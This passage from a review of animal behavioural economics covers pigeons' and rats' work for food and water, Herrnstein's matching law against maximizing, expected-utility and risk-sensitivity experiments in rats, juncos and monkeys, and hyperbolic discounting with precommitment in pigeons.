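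*Inelastic Supply* (1992) tested whether satiation or shortage of time could explain how much pigeons peck for food on interval schedules. One experiment varied how often food became available and kept session length constant. Another kept the number of rewards per session constant, so that more frequent rewards did not mean more food overall. A third varied the size of the rewards but not their number. In all three, the birds made more pecks per reward when food was scarcer, and neither satiation nor the time available accounted for this. In seven of the nine birds in the first two experiments, the rate of pecking first rose and then fell as rewards became more frequent. This pattern supports economic theories over traditional reinforcement theories, but it equally supports regulatory theories, in which an animal's behaviour keeps its intake near a set level.

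Reinagel directly tested the simplest regulatory theory, that animals work for a fixed daily intake. The best-fitting targets for the four rats were 17 to 20 millilitres a day, but the rats drank much less than that when drops were small and more when drops were large. Some stayed healthy on 8 to 10 millilitres a day but worked for about three times as much when each millilitre took little work. The evidence against a fixed target was weaker when access was limited to two hours a day. Of four rats tested on both schedules, the utility model fitted two much better than a fixed target for each schedule did, and the two models fitted the other two rats about equally well.

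*Training Rats Using Water Rewards Without Water Restriction* describes a related experiment in which rats had unlimited free water. The water contained citric acid, which made it unpleasant, but it was enough to keep them healthy. The rats still did 84 per cent as many trials for plain water as when they had no other source, so most of their work was for water they preferred but did not need.

Fatigue could explain why animals give up at very low wages, when every reward takes a lot of work. It does not explain why rats do fewer trials when the drops get larger. It also does not fit the 1987 pigeons well, because the number of pecks per delivery had not changed and the birds had already kept up a higher rate.

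### From pressing less to valuing leisure

Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, define leisure as behaviour other than the response that earns the reward. Under this definition, an animal that responds less has more leisure, whatever it does with the time. The pigeons' choices show that they preferred less pecking with less food to their old combination of pecking and food, which was still available. This does not show that they enjoyed what they did instead, because they may only have disliked pecking.

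Prelec (1983) gives a utility function with separate terms for the value of food, the disutility of responding and the value of leisure. In a chamber with one key, however, the last two affect choices in the same way. Suppose each second of leisure is worth *b* and pecking has no disutility. Total utility is then the value of the food plus *b*(*T* − *tW*). If leisure is instead worth nothing and each peck lowers utility by *bt*, total utility is the value of the food minus *btW*. These totals differ only by the constant *bT*, so they rank every combination of food and work in the same order. Reinagel's β could therefore reflect the value of leisure, the disutility of responding or a mixture of the two. This means that an animal that places no value on leisure can still have a backward-bending supply curve.

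To separate the effects of effort and time, an experimenter has to change them independently. The model in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* treats the effort a rat perceives and the time it gives up as separate deterrents to working. Niyogi, Shizgal and Dayan (2014), in *Some Work and Some Play*, describe a task that keeps the effort low. A rat holds down an unweighted lever until its total holding time reaches a set amount, and then receives a pulse of rewarding brain stimulation. It can let go at any time to rest, groom or explore. Rats spent less of their time working when the required time was longer or the stimulation weaker. When the reward for the time required was intermediate, they took nearly all their leisure just after a reward and then worked without a break until the next one.

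Holding an unweighted lever takes little strength, so these results suggest that time matters to the rat apart from physical effort, although staying at the lever may be unpleasant in itself. Brain stimulation does not satiate, and the rats worked more for it when the wage was higher. The backward bend, in which animals work less at high wages of food or water, may therefore be due more to satiation than to a growing taste for leisure.

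Work need not be unpleasant, either. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain and rats pressed a lever for pellets even when the same food was freely available. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. Reinagel's rats, by contrast, would not do their task when they had unlimited free water. *When is it Worth Working?*, a plain-language account of that study, calls the task labour for this reason, and notes that mice will even work for the chance to run in a wheel. A wheel could also help to test whether animals value leisure. If an experimenter added one to the chamber without changing the wage or the lever, pressing would take the same effort, but the rat would have something better to do instead. A rat that then pressed less would be giving up food for something it wanted to do.

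## Matching or maximizing: a rival account of the same behaviour

Economists explain the price and wage experiments by supposing that an animal picks the best available combination of food, drink and rest. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues at Harvard proposed a simpler explanation, in which the animal compares the rate of reward from each source rather than whole combinations.

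They started from a regularity called the matching law. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses an animal makes to two sources, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards it gets from them, then

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

A pigeon that gets two thirds of its rewards from one key makes two thirds of its pecks there. A peck therefore brings the same average reward on either key: R₁/B₁ = R₂/B₂, where R is the number of rewards from a key and B is the number of pecks on it.

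### The 1961 experiment

Herrnstein reported the matching law in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961). Three hungry pigeons could each peck a red key or a white one, and a successful peck gave four seconds of access to grain. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, on which the wait until the next reward comes due varies around an average. Herrnstein chose the averages so that the two keys together always offered 40 rewards an hour.

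| Average wait on one key | Average wait on the other | Rewards offered per hour | Share of pecks to the first key if the bird matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 3 min | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 2.25 min | 4.5 min | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% |
| 1.8 min | 9 min | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% |
| 1.5 min | no rewards | 40 and 0 | 100% |

The birds spent 17 to 45 sessions on each pair, and Herrnstein averaged the last five. Their share of pecks to a key stayed within about 8 percentage points of the share of rewards they got from it.

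This result depended on a changeover delay, a period of 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys when no peck could be rewarded. When Herrnstein removed the delay, two birds that got about 66 per cent of their rewards from one key gave it only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks. Herrnstein attributed this to the first peck after a switch sometimes being rewarded, which reinforced switching.

Researchers now usually fit a looser version of the law to each animal:

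log(B₁/B₂) = a log(R₁/R₂) + log b

Here *b* measures bias towards one source and *a* measures sensitivity to the difference in rewards. According to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, *a* is typically about 0.8 in animals and the equation accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variation. At that sensitivity, an animal that gets four times as many rewards from one source as from the other responds to it only about three times as often. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* describes this pattern, called undermatching, as the common finding in studies of pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and people.

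### Melioration

The matching law describes where behaviour settles, and Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed a rule, which they called melioration, for how it gets there. Under this rule, an animal shifts its time towards whichever source currently yields more reward per unit of time spent on it, so it needs only a running average for each source. If one interval key is yielding more, the bird spends more time there. But the rewards become available no faster than before, so each minute on that key now brings fewer of them. The bird stops shifting when a minute on either key yields the same reward, and at that point it is matching.

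In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein uses an example from tennis to show how this rule can go wrong. A player facing an opponent at the net can hit a lob or a passing shot. A lob wins the point 90 per cent of the time when it is a complete surprise and 10 per cent when the opponent fully expects it. For a passing shot, the figures are 40 and 30 per cent. If the chances change in a straight line between these extremes, the two shots do equally well when the player lobs two thirds of the time, and the player then wins about 37 per cent of the points. Lobbing about 39 per cent of the time would win about 44 per cent. Almost everyone Herrnstein asked said they would use whichever shot was working better, which leads to winning only 37 per cent.

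Vaughan, Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec also tested 17 volunteers who earned a few cents for every press of either of two keys. The wait after pressing key 1 was always two seconds shorter than after key 2, but both waits grew as the volunteer chose key 1 more often. A volunteer who always pressed key 2 waited 4 seconds after each press, while one who always pressed key 1 waited 6. All but one of the volunteers chose key 1 most of the time. Herrnstein and colleagues (1993) later found that explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly overcame this tendency.

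### Why two interval keys cannot settle the question

A pigeon trying to get as many rewards as possible from two interval keys would also roughly match. It gets more rewards if it keeps visiting both, and *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* describes matching in this setting as optimal or nearly so. This is why a simulated animal that maximized its rewards could reproduce Herrnstein's law.

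Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, found a different problem with the maximizing account. If a bird pecks 100 times a minute at two keys whose average waits are 3 and 6 minutes, it gets the most food, 29.56 rewards an hour, by pecking the richer key twice as often as the poorer one. Pecking both equally brings 29.51, and even pecking the poorer key twice as often brings about 29.35. Chance moves the hourly count by about five rewards, so the bird would need hundreds of hours to find the best split by trying different ones, yet many animals match within a session or two. Comparing the keys is easier, because the bird only has to tell about 20 rewards an hour from about 10.

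### A ratio key beside an interval key

Matching and maximizing predict different behaviour when one key has a ratio schedule. Suppose the ratio key gives a reward on average once every 30 pecks and the bird pecks 60 times a minute, so an hour spent there brings 120 rewards. On the other key, a reward becomes available about once a minute and stays available until the bird collects it.

| Division of time | Rewards from the ratio key | Rewards from the interval key | Rewards per hour spent on the interval key | Total per hour |
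|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each key | 60 | about 60 | about 120 | about 120 |
| Nine tenths on the ratio key | 108 | 55 to 60 | 550 to 600 | about 165 |

If the bird splits its time evenly between the keys, each yields 120 rewards per hour spent on it, so the bird is matching. If it spends nine tenths of its time on the ratio key, it gets over a third more food for the same number of pecks. But a bird that meliorates cannot keep to that division, because its brief visits to the interval key yield food at such a high rate that it makes more of them.

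The figure of 165 depends on brief visits collecting nearly all the interval rewards. A bird that makes every tenth peck on the interval key checks it every 10 seconds, and if rewards come due at random it collects about 55 an hour. A changeover delay makes such quick checks useless. If the bird instead visits for 3 seconds in every 30, it collects about 47 an hour, for a total of roughly 155. The changeover delay therefore reduces the advantage of maximizing here but does not remove it.

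Matching also implies, oddly, that a bird that still uses the ratio key would get just as much food if the experimenter took the interval key away. The ratio key always yields 120 rewards per hour spent on it, and matching makes the interval key yield the same, so the total is 120 per hour whatever the interval schedule offers. Prelec proves this result in general.

### What the pigeons did

Herrnstein and Gene Heyman ran this kind of experiment on four pigeons in 1979. By Prelec's account, the birds came close to matching and gave up about 60 rewards an hour, or 30 per cent of their total. However, they pecked the ratio key 1.8 times as much as exact matching requires, which Prelec attributes to faster pecking on ratio schedules.

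Three of the conditions combined the same 30-peck ratio schedule with interval schedules offering 90, 120 and 240 rewards an hour. Two birds made substantial use of the ratio key, and their average totals in these conditions were 269, 249 and 271. Raising the interval schedule's offer from 90 to 240 rewards an hour added almost nothing to their totals, as the matching law predicts. The other two birds hardly used the ratio key, and their totals rose, so the evidence for this unusual prediction comes from just two pigeons.

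Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*, made the two alternatives equally effortful. An alternative's ratio-like rewards came closer with time spent on it rather than with pecks, and a single peck let the bird switch. In one condition, two pigeons started by chance close to the best division of their time. Herrnstein reports that over several weeks they drifted towards matching and lost more than a third of their food. This is harder to explain than a failure to find the maximum, because the birds had been near it and moved away.

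Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaughan (1981) tested melioration on pigeons in *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*. When Bland and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, most of their birds followed changes in the local conditions of reward. Herrnstein also cites Alasdair Houston's work on pied wagtails near Oxford, which spend too much time at a food source they need to check only occasionally.

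One objection is that the schedules themselves might produce matching. *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* simulated responses to such schedules with various preferences for one key and got matching every time. The objection cannot hold for every schedule, because in the worked example a bird that makes nine tenths of its pecks on the ratio key gets only about two thirds of its rewards there. The objection also does not explain why the 1986 birds drifted.

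### Leisure and the flexibility of utility

Rachlin, Kagel and Battalio replied in 1980 that pigeons want leisure as well as food. An interval key needs only occasional pecks, so a bird might reasonably give up some food for the extra leisure it allows. Green and colleagues then designed an experiment that removed most of the difference in leisure. Pecks on one key counted only towards that key's ratio, while pecks on the other counted towards both. The birds tended to favour the second key, as maximizing predicts.

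Prelec answers that leisure cannot explain the original results. Let a bird's utility be U(F, W, L), where F is its total food, W its total pecks and L its leisure. If it moves one peck from the interval key to the ratio key, W and L stay the same and only F changes. So however much the bird likes leisure, it does best where one more peck adds the same food on either key:

∂F/∂B₁ = ∂F/∂B₂

The pigeons were far from that point. A bird that wanted more rest could have pecked the interval key less often and lost hardly any food. The equal-effort experiment of 1986 also counts against the leisure explanation.

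In 1983 Kagel, Battalio and Green argued that responding might become more burdensome the more a bird does of it. Prelec (1983), in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, points out that this helps the maximizing account only if the burden rises separately on each key. That would mean birds find it burdensome to divide their pecks unevenly, and nobody had given a reason why they should. Prelec also discusses data from an experiment by Green with the same design as the leisure test. To maximize, the birds would have had to favour the second key about 4 to 9 times as strongly as matching required, and they did not.

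Another of Prelec's arguments uses an experiment by Catania and Reynolds with only one key, in which a pigeon pecked 72 times a minute for rewards that came due every 5.4 minutes on average. At that speed, extra pecks earned less than one extra reward per 150,000. If the bird cared only about totals, it should have pecked at least as fast on a ratio schedule that paid once every 150,000 pecks, which means about 35 hours of continuous pecking per reward. The economists replied that no bird would find this worthwhile. Prelec agrees, and asks why the bird then accepted such a poor return on the interval key. The matching rule predicts that it would peck equally fast on a ratio schedule that paid once every 400 pecks or so, which is realistic.

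Prelec's deeper objection is that a theorist can adjust utility until it fits the behaviour. Herrnstein likewise complains that the only limit on an inferred utility is the behaviour used to infer it. A theorist could save maximizing by giving leisure a different value at each key, but the bird's preferences would then depend on the schedule and could no longer predict its behaviour on a new one. Prelec and Herrnstein acknowledge that matching theorists can also rescale the value of rewards to fit the data. Prelec's tests are persuasive mainly because they use cases in which most of these adjustments cancel out.

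### Whole outcomes or a local rule

By 1988 neither strict matching nor strict maximizing fitted all the data. In *Is There a Decisive Test Between Matching and Maximizing?*, Rachlin, Green and Tormey (1988) let pigeons earn food only while on the ratio schedule and collect it only while on the interval schedule. Simple matching predicted that the birds would spend all their time on the interval schedule, where they would have earned nothing. They spent about a quarter of their time on the ratio schedule, but got only about a third of the food that strict maximizing predicted. Rachlin and colleagues suggest that the birds were maximizing but gave less weight to delayed food, and they call the two theories compatible points of view.

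Prelec had already argued that a theory based on delay abandons the economists' main claim, that animals rank the total food, pecking and rest of a whole session. On Vaughan's interval schedules, pecking faster than a low minimum rate brought no extra food, yet six birds still pecked about 65 times a minute for 60 rewards an hour. If the experimenter rewarded short pauses instead of pecks, the same combinations of food, pecking and rest would be available, so an animal that ranked those combinations would peck as before. An animal that wanted food soon would pause more. If we read its behaviour as a ranking of totals, its taste for rest would seem to have changed, although only the timing of the food had.

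Theorists have since narrowed the gap between matching and maximizing. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, proved that a learning rule aimed at the highest average reward leads to matching if it does not account for how past choices affect the rewards now available. Baum and Aparicio (1999), in *Optimality and concurrent variable-interval variable-ratio schedules*, treat melioration as one kind of optimality model. An animal may also have good reasons to use such a rule. In simulations reported in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, matching obtained 86.7 per cent of the possible gain after a single evaluation of the options, while maximizing needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well.

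These results make matching look less foolish, but a matching animal still does not rank outcomes. In Prelec's terms, a maximizer ranks whole ways of dividing its time, while a matcher has a separate value for each activity and tries to make those values equal. This difference affects what we can infer from choice. By the logic of revealed preference, a pigeon that gets 120 rewards an hour when the same number of pecks could bring 165 has shown that it prefers less food for the same work. Yet when the return from each source does not depend on how often the animal uses it, melioration and maximizing both lead it to choose the better source every time.

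On interval and ratio schedules, the evidence favours a local rule, though not the exact matching law. The price experiments are less clear. A meliorating rat would also shift towards a drink if each press for it brought more, but Prelec concedes that the simple matching theory does not directly cover choices between different goods, such as food and water. The downward-sloping demand curves may therefore come from animals that rank bundles or from animals that only compare two levers.

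## Choosing between gambles: expected utility and risk in rats, birds and monkeys

Matching and maximizing agree when one lever is simply better than the other, but it is less clear which lever is better when each press brings an uncertain reward. An animal that cares only about averages would be indifferent between three food pellets for certain and an even chance of six or none. Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995) acknowledge in *Choices over uncertain outcomes* that they analysed only the average rate of reward when rewards in their labour-supply experiments were unpredictable. That can miss something important, since two of Madden and colleagues' pigeons worked far harder when the number of responses needed to get food was unpredictable.

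In the 1960s psychologists offered animals identical rewards with different probabilities. Any sensible theory predicts the same choice between such options, so those experiments reveal little about attitudes to risk. Gambles that differ in both the size and the probability of the reward are more informative.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern largely formalized, assigns a utility *u* to each reward and values a gamble by its average utility:

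EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each *x* is a possible reward and each *p* its probability. If every extra pellet adds less utility than the one before, the utility curve is concave and the animal prefers three certain pellets to an even chance of six or none, which economists call being risk-averse. If every extra pellet adds more, the curve is convex and the animal prefers the gamble. In the budget experiments, the utility functions only had to rank bundles correctly. In expected utility theory, the sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter, because they determine which gambles the animal accepts.

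*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) lists the four axioms behind expected utility theory. Two require that the animal can rank any two gambles and that its ranking is transitive. The third, continuity, requires that if the animal prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If we set the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0, the utility of B is *p*, so continuity lets us measure utility as well as rank the options. An animal that always chose the gamble with the largest possible reward, however unlikely, would violate this axiom.

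The fourth axiom, independence, requires that an animal that prefers A to B still prefers A when the experimenter mixes both with the same third gamble G:

pA + (1 − p)G ≻ pB + (1 − p)G

The usual test is the common-ratio problem, in which G gives no reward, so mixing it with each gamble reduces both chances of winning by the same factor.

| Option | Reward | Average pellets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 pellets for certain | 3 |
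| B | 80% chance of 4 pellets | 3.2 |
| C | 25% chance of 3 pellets | 0.75 |
| D | 20% chance of 4 pellets | 0.8 |

If getting no pellets has a utility of 0, an animal prefers A to B when u(3) is greater than 0.8u(4). It prefers C to D when 0.25u(3) is greater than 0.2u(4), which is the same condition with both sides divided by four. C is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of getting A, and D to a one-in-four chance of getting B. An animal that takes A should therefore take C, whatever the shape of its utility curve. Many people choose A and D instead. Economists call this an Allais-type violation, after Maurice Allais, who published problems of this kind in 1953.

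### The rat experiments

Most tests on people had used hypothetical payoffs, so a defender of expected utility theory could say that the subjects had too little experience or too little at stake. MacDonald (1984), in *Experimental studies of individual choice behavior in uncertain contexts*, a dissertation in economics, tried to answer both objections by having rats choose repeatedly between gambles for food they needed. One experiment used gambles with equal averages but different spreads to test whether the rats were risk-averse and whether their choices between pairs were transitive. Another varied the rats' total daily food from too little to survive on long-term to nearly as much as they wanted. A third adapted the common-ratio problem. In 1985 Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald reported that rats choosing between food rewards made Allais-type violations of the theory.

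The group then tested losses instead of gains, with parallel experiments on people, who also faced real losses. *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves* (Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald, 1990) reports the standard violations in both species. The human result is therefore hard to attribute to hypothetical stakes, or to anything that depends on language or arithmetic.

However, a rat has to learn the odds from experience, and some odds take much longer to learn than others. With the probabilities in the table, a rat needs on average only five tries at B to meet a failure, but it would need about 550 tries each at C and D before the difference between 25 and 20 per cent stood out clearly from chance. A rat that had not noticed the difference would sensibly take D for its larger reward, and would appear to violate independence without having unusual preferences about risk. *Risky choice*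 (Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz, 2022) mentions insufficient learning as a known problem with the rodent tests.

The later rat experiments also tested a proposed repair to the theory. For gambles over three fixed rewards, we can plot the probability of the worst reward along the horizontal axis and the probability of the best along the vertical axis, as EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis* explains. All possible gambles then fall within a triangle. Under expected utility, the lines joining equally good gambles are straight and parallel, with the slope

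(u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂)

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the worst, middle and best rewards. A steeper line means more risk aversion, because the animal demands a larger rise in the chance of the best reward to make up for a given rise in the chance of the worst. The economist Mark Machina suggested that the lines fan out, becoming steeper as the gambles get better. An animal would then be cautious between A and B, which are good gambles, and bolder between C and D, which are poor ones.

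In the experiments on losses, neither rats' nor people's choices fanned out in the corner of the triangle where the worst reward is most likely. MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio (1991), in *Animals' Choices Over Uncertain Outcomes*, found that rats' choices did fan out in that corner but fanned in where the best reward was likely. The rats also violated betweenness, a weaker axiom under which a mixture of two gambles must rank somewhere between them. Their departures from expected utility were therefore systematic, but Machina's fanning-out hypothesis did not account for them.

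### Gambling to survive the night

Biologists approached risk by asking which choices would keep an animal alive. Suppose a small bird needs 10 more seeds to survive a winter night and can have either 8 seeds for certain or an even chance of 4 or 12. The safe option kills it, so it should gamble. If it needs only 6 seeds, the gamble is what might kill it. The energy budget rule generalizes this example. With reserves x₀, an average gain of *g* per hour and *t* hours until dusk, a bird that needs x* to survive should choose the more variable food source when

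x₀ + gt < x*

and the steadier source when the total is above x*.

This approach partly answers Herrnstein's complaint that only behaviour constrains an inferred utility. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, point out that biologists define an animal's reproductive value independently of its choices. Biologists can therefore use the energy budget rule to predict the shape of the utility curve before observing those choices, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

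Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test in 1980. Yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the juncos' utility curves as concave when the birds were getting plenty of energy and convex when they were not.

In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) repeated the test on four birds of a related species. At 10 °C, a 19-gram junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant, 602 of them after its morning feed. Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours and then fed the bird at a set rate. Each experiment began with 24 trials in which only one of the feeding stations offered food at a time, so that the bird could learn what each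 provided. The bird then chose freely between the stations 25 times, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

| Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds by dusk (602 needed) | Preferred fixed | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

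Caraco's figures make it doubtful that the birds switched because gambling improved their chances of getting enough food. The larger reward in each gamble was never more than twice the average, so a bird on the lowest rate that won every time would have collected only 540 seeds by dusk, fewer than the 602 it needed. On the highest rate, some 180 gambles that each yielded 0 or 10 seeds would seldom have given a total more than about 135 seeds from 900. The 602 seeds are only an approximate threshold for survival, because a bird can also draw on its fat, but the choice of station still made little difference to whether the bird met its needs. The juncos may have been following a rule of thumb, such as gambling when food comes slowly, that works in other conditions.

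Later evidence for the rule has been weak. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* describes a 1990 experiment that matched its predictions, in which yellow-eyed juncos preferred variable rewards in the cold and fixed ones in warmer conditions. But Houston and Rosenström cite a count by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice working for sugar did the opposite of what the rule predicts. They were indifferent to risk when they had eaten and drunk freely, and avoided it when deprived of food or water. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* partly followed the rule. They avoided risky food patches when travel between patches was quick, but became indifferent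 to risk, rather than seeking it, when travel was slow.

The order of choices is another problem for the energy budget rule. A bird that gambles because it is short of energy and then loses is even shorter of energy, so under the rule it should never switch to the safe option after a loss. Houston and Rosenström note that monkeys often do switch after a loss and stay with the gamble after a win, which looks more like learning from the latest outcome than tracking an energy budget. They also observe that experimenters' predictions may fail to capture the environment in which a species evolved, so a failed test does not always refute the theory. With so many failed tests, though, hunger alone is a poor guide to whether an animal will gamble.

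### Monkeys with thousands of trials

Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge dealt with the learning problem by showing rhesus monkeys the odds on a screen and training them for months to read those odds. In most of these experiments, a horizontal bar represented a possible drink. The bar's height on the screen showed the amount of liquid, and its width showed the probability. The monkey chose between two such displays with a joystick and received the outcome at once.

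For the 2021 test of continuity, the experimenters trained four male monkeys on more than 10,000 trials each. The monkeys chose between a middling reward and a gamble that gave either a better or a worse one, and the experimenters raised the probability of the better reward in steps. All four monkeys went from rejecting the gamble to preferring it, so each was indifferent at some probability in between. The result held when the experimenters replaced the certain amounts with gambles. It rules out the possibility that the monkeys looked only at the amount or only at the probability. It does not favor expected utility over most rival theories of risky choice, because they also assume continuity.

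Independence is a stricter requirement. In the 2022 experiment, three monkeys chose among gambles over 0, 0.25 and 0.5 millilitres of juice or water, in common-ratio tests and a related type of test. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues distinguished reversals, in which a monkey chose A over B, and D over C, more than half the time, from smaller shifts in how often it chose each option. They found relatively few reversals but many shifts, some in the Allais direction and some in the opposite direction.

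Shifts are weaker evidence against the axiom than reversals, because scaling down the probabilities also scales down the difference in expected utility. A monkey that makes more mistakes when options are close in value will therefore choose less consistently, even if its preferences satisfy the axiom. The experimenters compared theories that allow for this variability, and the model that fit best was one in which the monkey also weights probabilities. For example, suppose an animal values each pellet equally but treats an 80 per cent chance as 61 per cent, a 25 per cent chance as 29 per cent and a 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent. It then values A at 3, B at about 2.4, C at 0.87 and D at 1.04, so it chooses A over B and D over C.

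*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices of two monkeys, which completed 30,997 and 11,492 trials, with those of 126 people choosing online for up to 20 dollars. A statistical model fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choice rates well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. Models fitted to each monkey predicted the people's choices with correlations of 0.73 and 0.69. But the model used little more than the chances of the best and worst rewards, so any two species that like better odds would resemble each other on this measure.

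Violations of independence are a better test of whether the species share something more specific, and for these the correlation was only 0.08, not significantly different from zero. Both monkeys violated the axiom in both directions, while the people's choices showed no significant violations on average. The utility curves also differed, with people generally more risk-averse. Seak and colleagues found no significant difference in the shape of the probability weighting and suggest that the two species share a mechanism for it, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence for this with only two monkeys.

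### Does the curve belong to the animal or the task?

The monkeys' training removes the main doubt about the rats, but it also affects what the results mean. In the continuity experiment, the monkeys spent one to two months learning single displays and another two to four choosing between them. The experimenters started collecting data only when preferences seemed stable and the monkeys clearly distinguished the new gambles. This scale is typical of such research, and in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, two other monkeys made 44,883 and 19,292 decisions. These experiments show that a monkey can come to choose in an orderly way, but not that it had a stable rate of exchange between juice and probability before training. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that long experience may also explain why outright reversals were rare.

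In *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single utility curve could explain both kinds of choice. They first had two monkeys choose between a gamble, with equal chances of 0 or 0.5 millilitres of juice, and various certain amounts. They assigned half the maximum utility to the certain amount that a monkey chose as often as the gamble, then used that amount in further gambles to estimate the rest of the curve. Both monkeys were risk-seeking for small rewards and risk-averse for large ones. The researchers then estimated utility without risk from how reliably each monkey picked the larger of two certain amounts. The risky and riskless curves differed even after the researchers accounted for probability weighting, which is hard to explain if each monkey uses one utility curve for every choice.

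Attitudes to risk also change with the setting. Houston and Rosenström report that rhesus monkeys have repeatedly sought risk in the laboratory but avoided it when foraging in a large enclosure. In another experiment, they gambled more when they had learned the odds from experience than when a picture showed the odds. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup might hide food, but sought risk when one of several cups certainly did, although the chance of finding food was the same. Capuchins also respond to whether an experimenter presents a gamble as a gain or a loss.

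A utility function fitted to one set of choices can still predict choices in new contexts, as it did in work on monkeys and honeybees that Houston and Rosenström cite. But a function fitted to one laboratory task would not have predicted that the same species avoids risk in a large enclosure.

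## Choosing between now and later: preference reversal and precommitment in pigeons

Just as attitudes to risk changed with the setting in the gambling experiments, choices between an early reward and a late one can change when only the time until both rewards differs. Kagel and Green took up such choices with the biologist Thomas Caraco in 1986, according to the chapter in Roth's volume, but psychologists had already studied them in pigeons for more than a decade.

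### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

To discount a reward is to value it less because it is delayed. An exponential discounter takes off the same percentage for every second of delay:

V = A · d^D

Here V is the value of the reward now, A its amount, D the delay in seconds and d the fraction of value that survives each second. A hyperbolic discounter's values fall steeply at first and then more slowly:

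V = A/(1 + kD)

The number k measures how steeply the value of food falls with delay. Suppose one animal discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, while for another, food loses 20 per cent of its value with each second of delay. Both choose between 2 units of food and 4 units that arrive four seconds later.

| Delay added to both rewards | Hyperbolic: 2 units | Hyperbolic: 4 units | Exponential: 2 units | Exponential: 4 units |
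|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.64 |
| 3 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 10 seconds | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The hyperbolic animal takes the smaller reward when it is available at once, but prefers the larger one when both are delayed by another ten seconds. If it could choose in advance and then choose again at the last moment, it would switch from the larger reward to the smaller one. The exponential animal would never switch, because adding *t* seconds to both delays multiplies both values by the same number, d^t, so the reward that was worth more still is. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) point out in *Don’t Let Me Do That!* that every discount curve that is not exponential allows reversals.

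The economist Robert Strotz described preference reversal in people in the 1950s. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, credits him with noticing that people's preferences often change over time even when they have learned nothing new, and with drawing a discount curve that drops quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. The matching law points to a similar curve. According to *Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems*, it implies that a reward's value is inversely proportional to its delay. That would make an immediate reward infinitely valuable, so the hyperbolic formula includes a 1 in the denominator to prevent this.

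### Pigeons that change their minds

In an experiment on preference reversal published in 1972, Rachlin and Green let pigeons choose between 2 seconds of access to grain immediately and 4 seconds of access after a 4-second delay. The pigeons invariably took the small, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. Pecking the first key led, after T seconds, to the same choice between rewards. Pecking the second led, after the same T seconds, to the large, delayed reward alone. When T was short, the pigeons pecked the first key and then took the small reward. When T was long, they pecked the second key. Zentall, Case and Berry (2016), in *Early commitment facilitates optimal choice by pigeons*, note that choosing as little as 8 seconds before the small reward was enough for the pigeons to commit to the large one.

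Psychologists call this precommitment, which means removing an option that one would otherwise take later. But a pigeon can make this choice without any interest in restricting itself. If it always takes the small reward when it can, one key in effect brings a little grain after T seconds and the other brings more grain after T + 4 seconds. The pigeon only has to compare those two outcomes.

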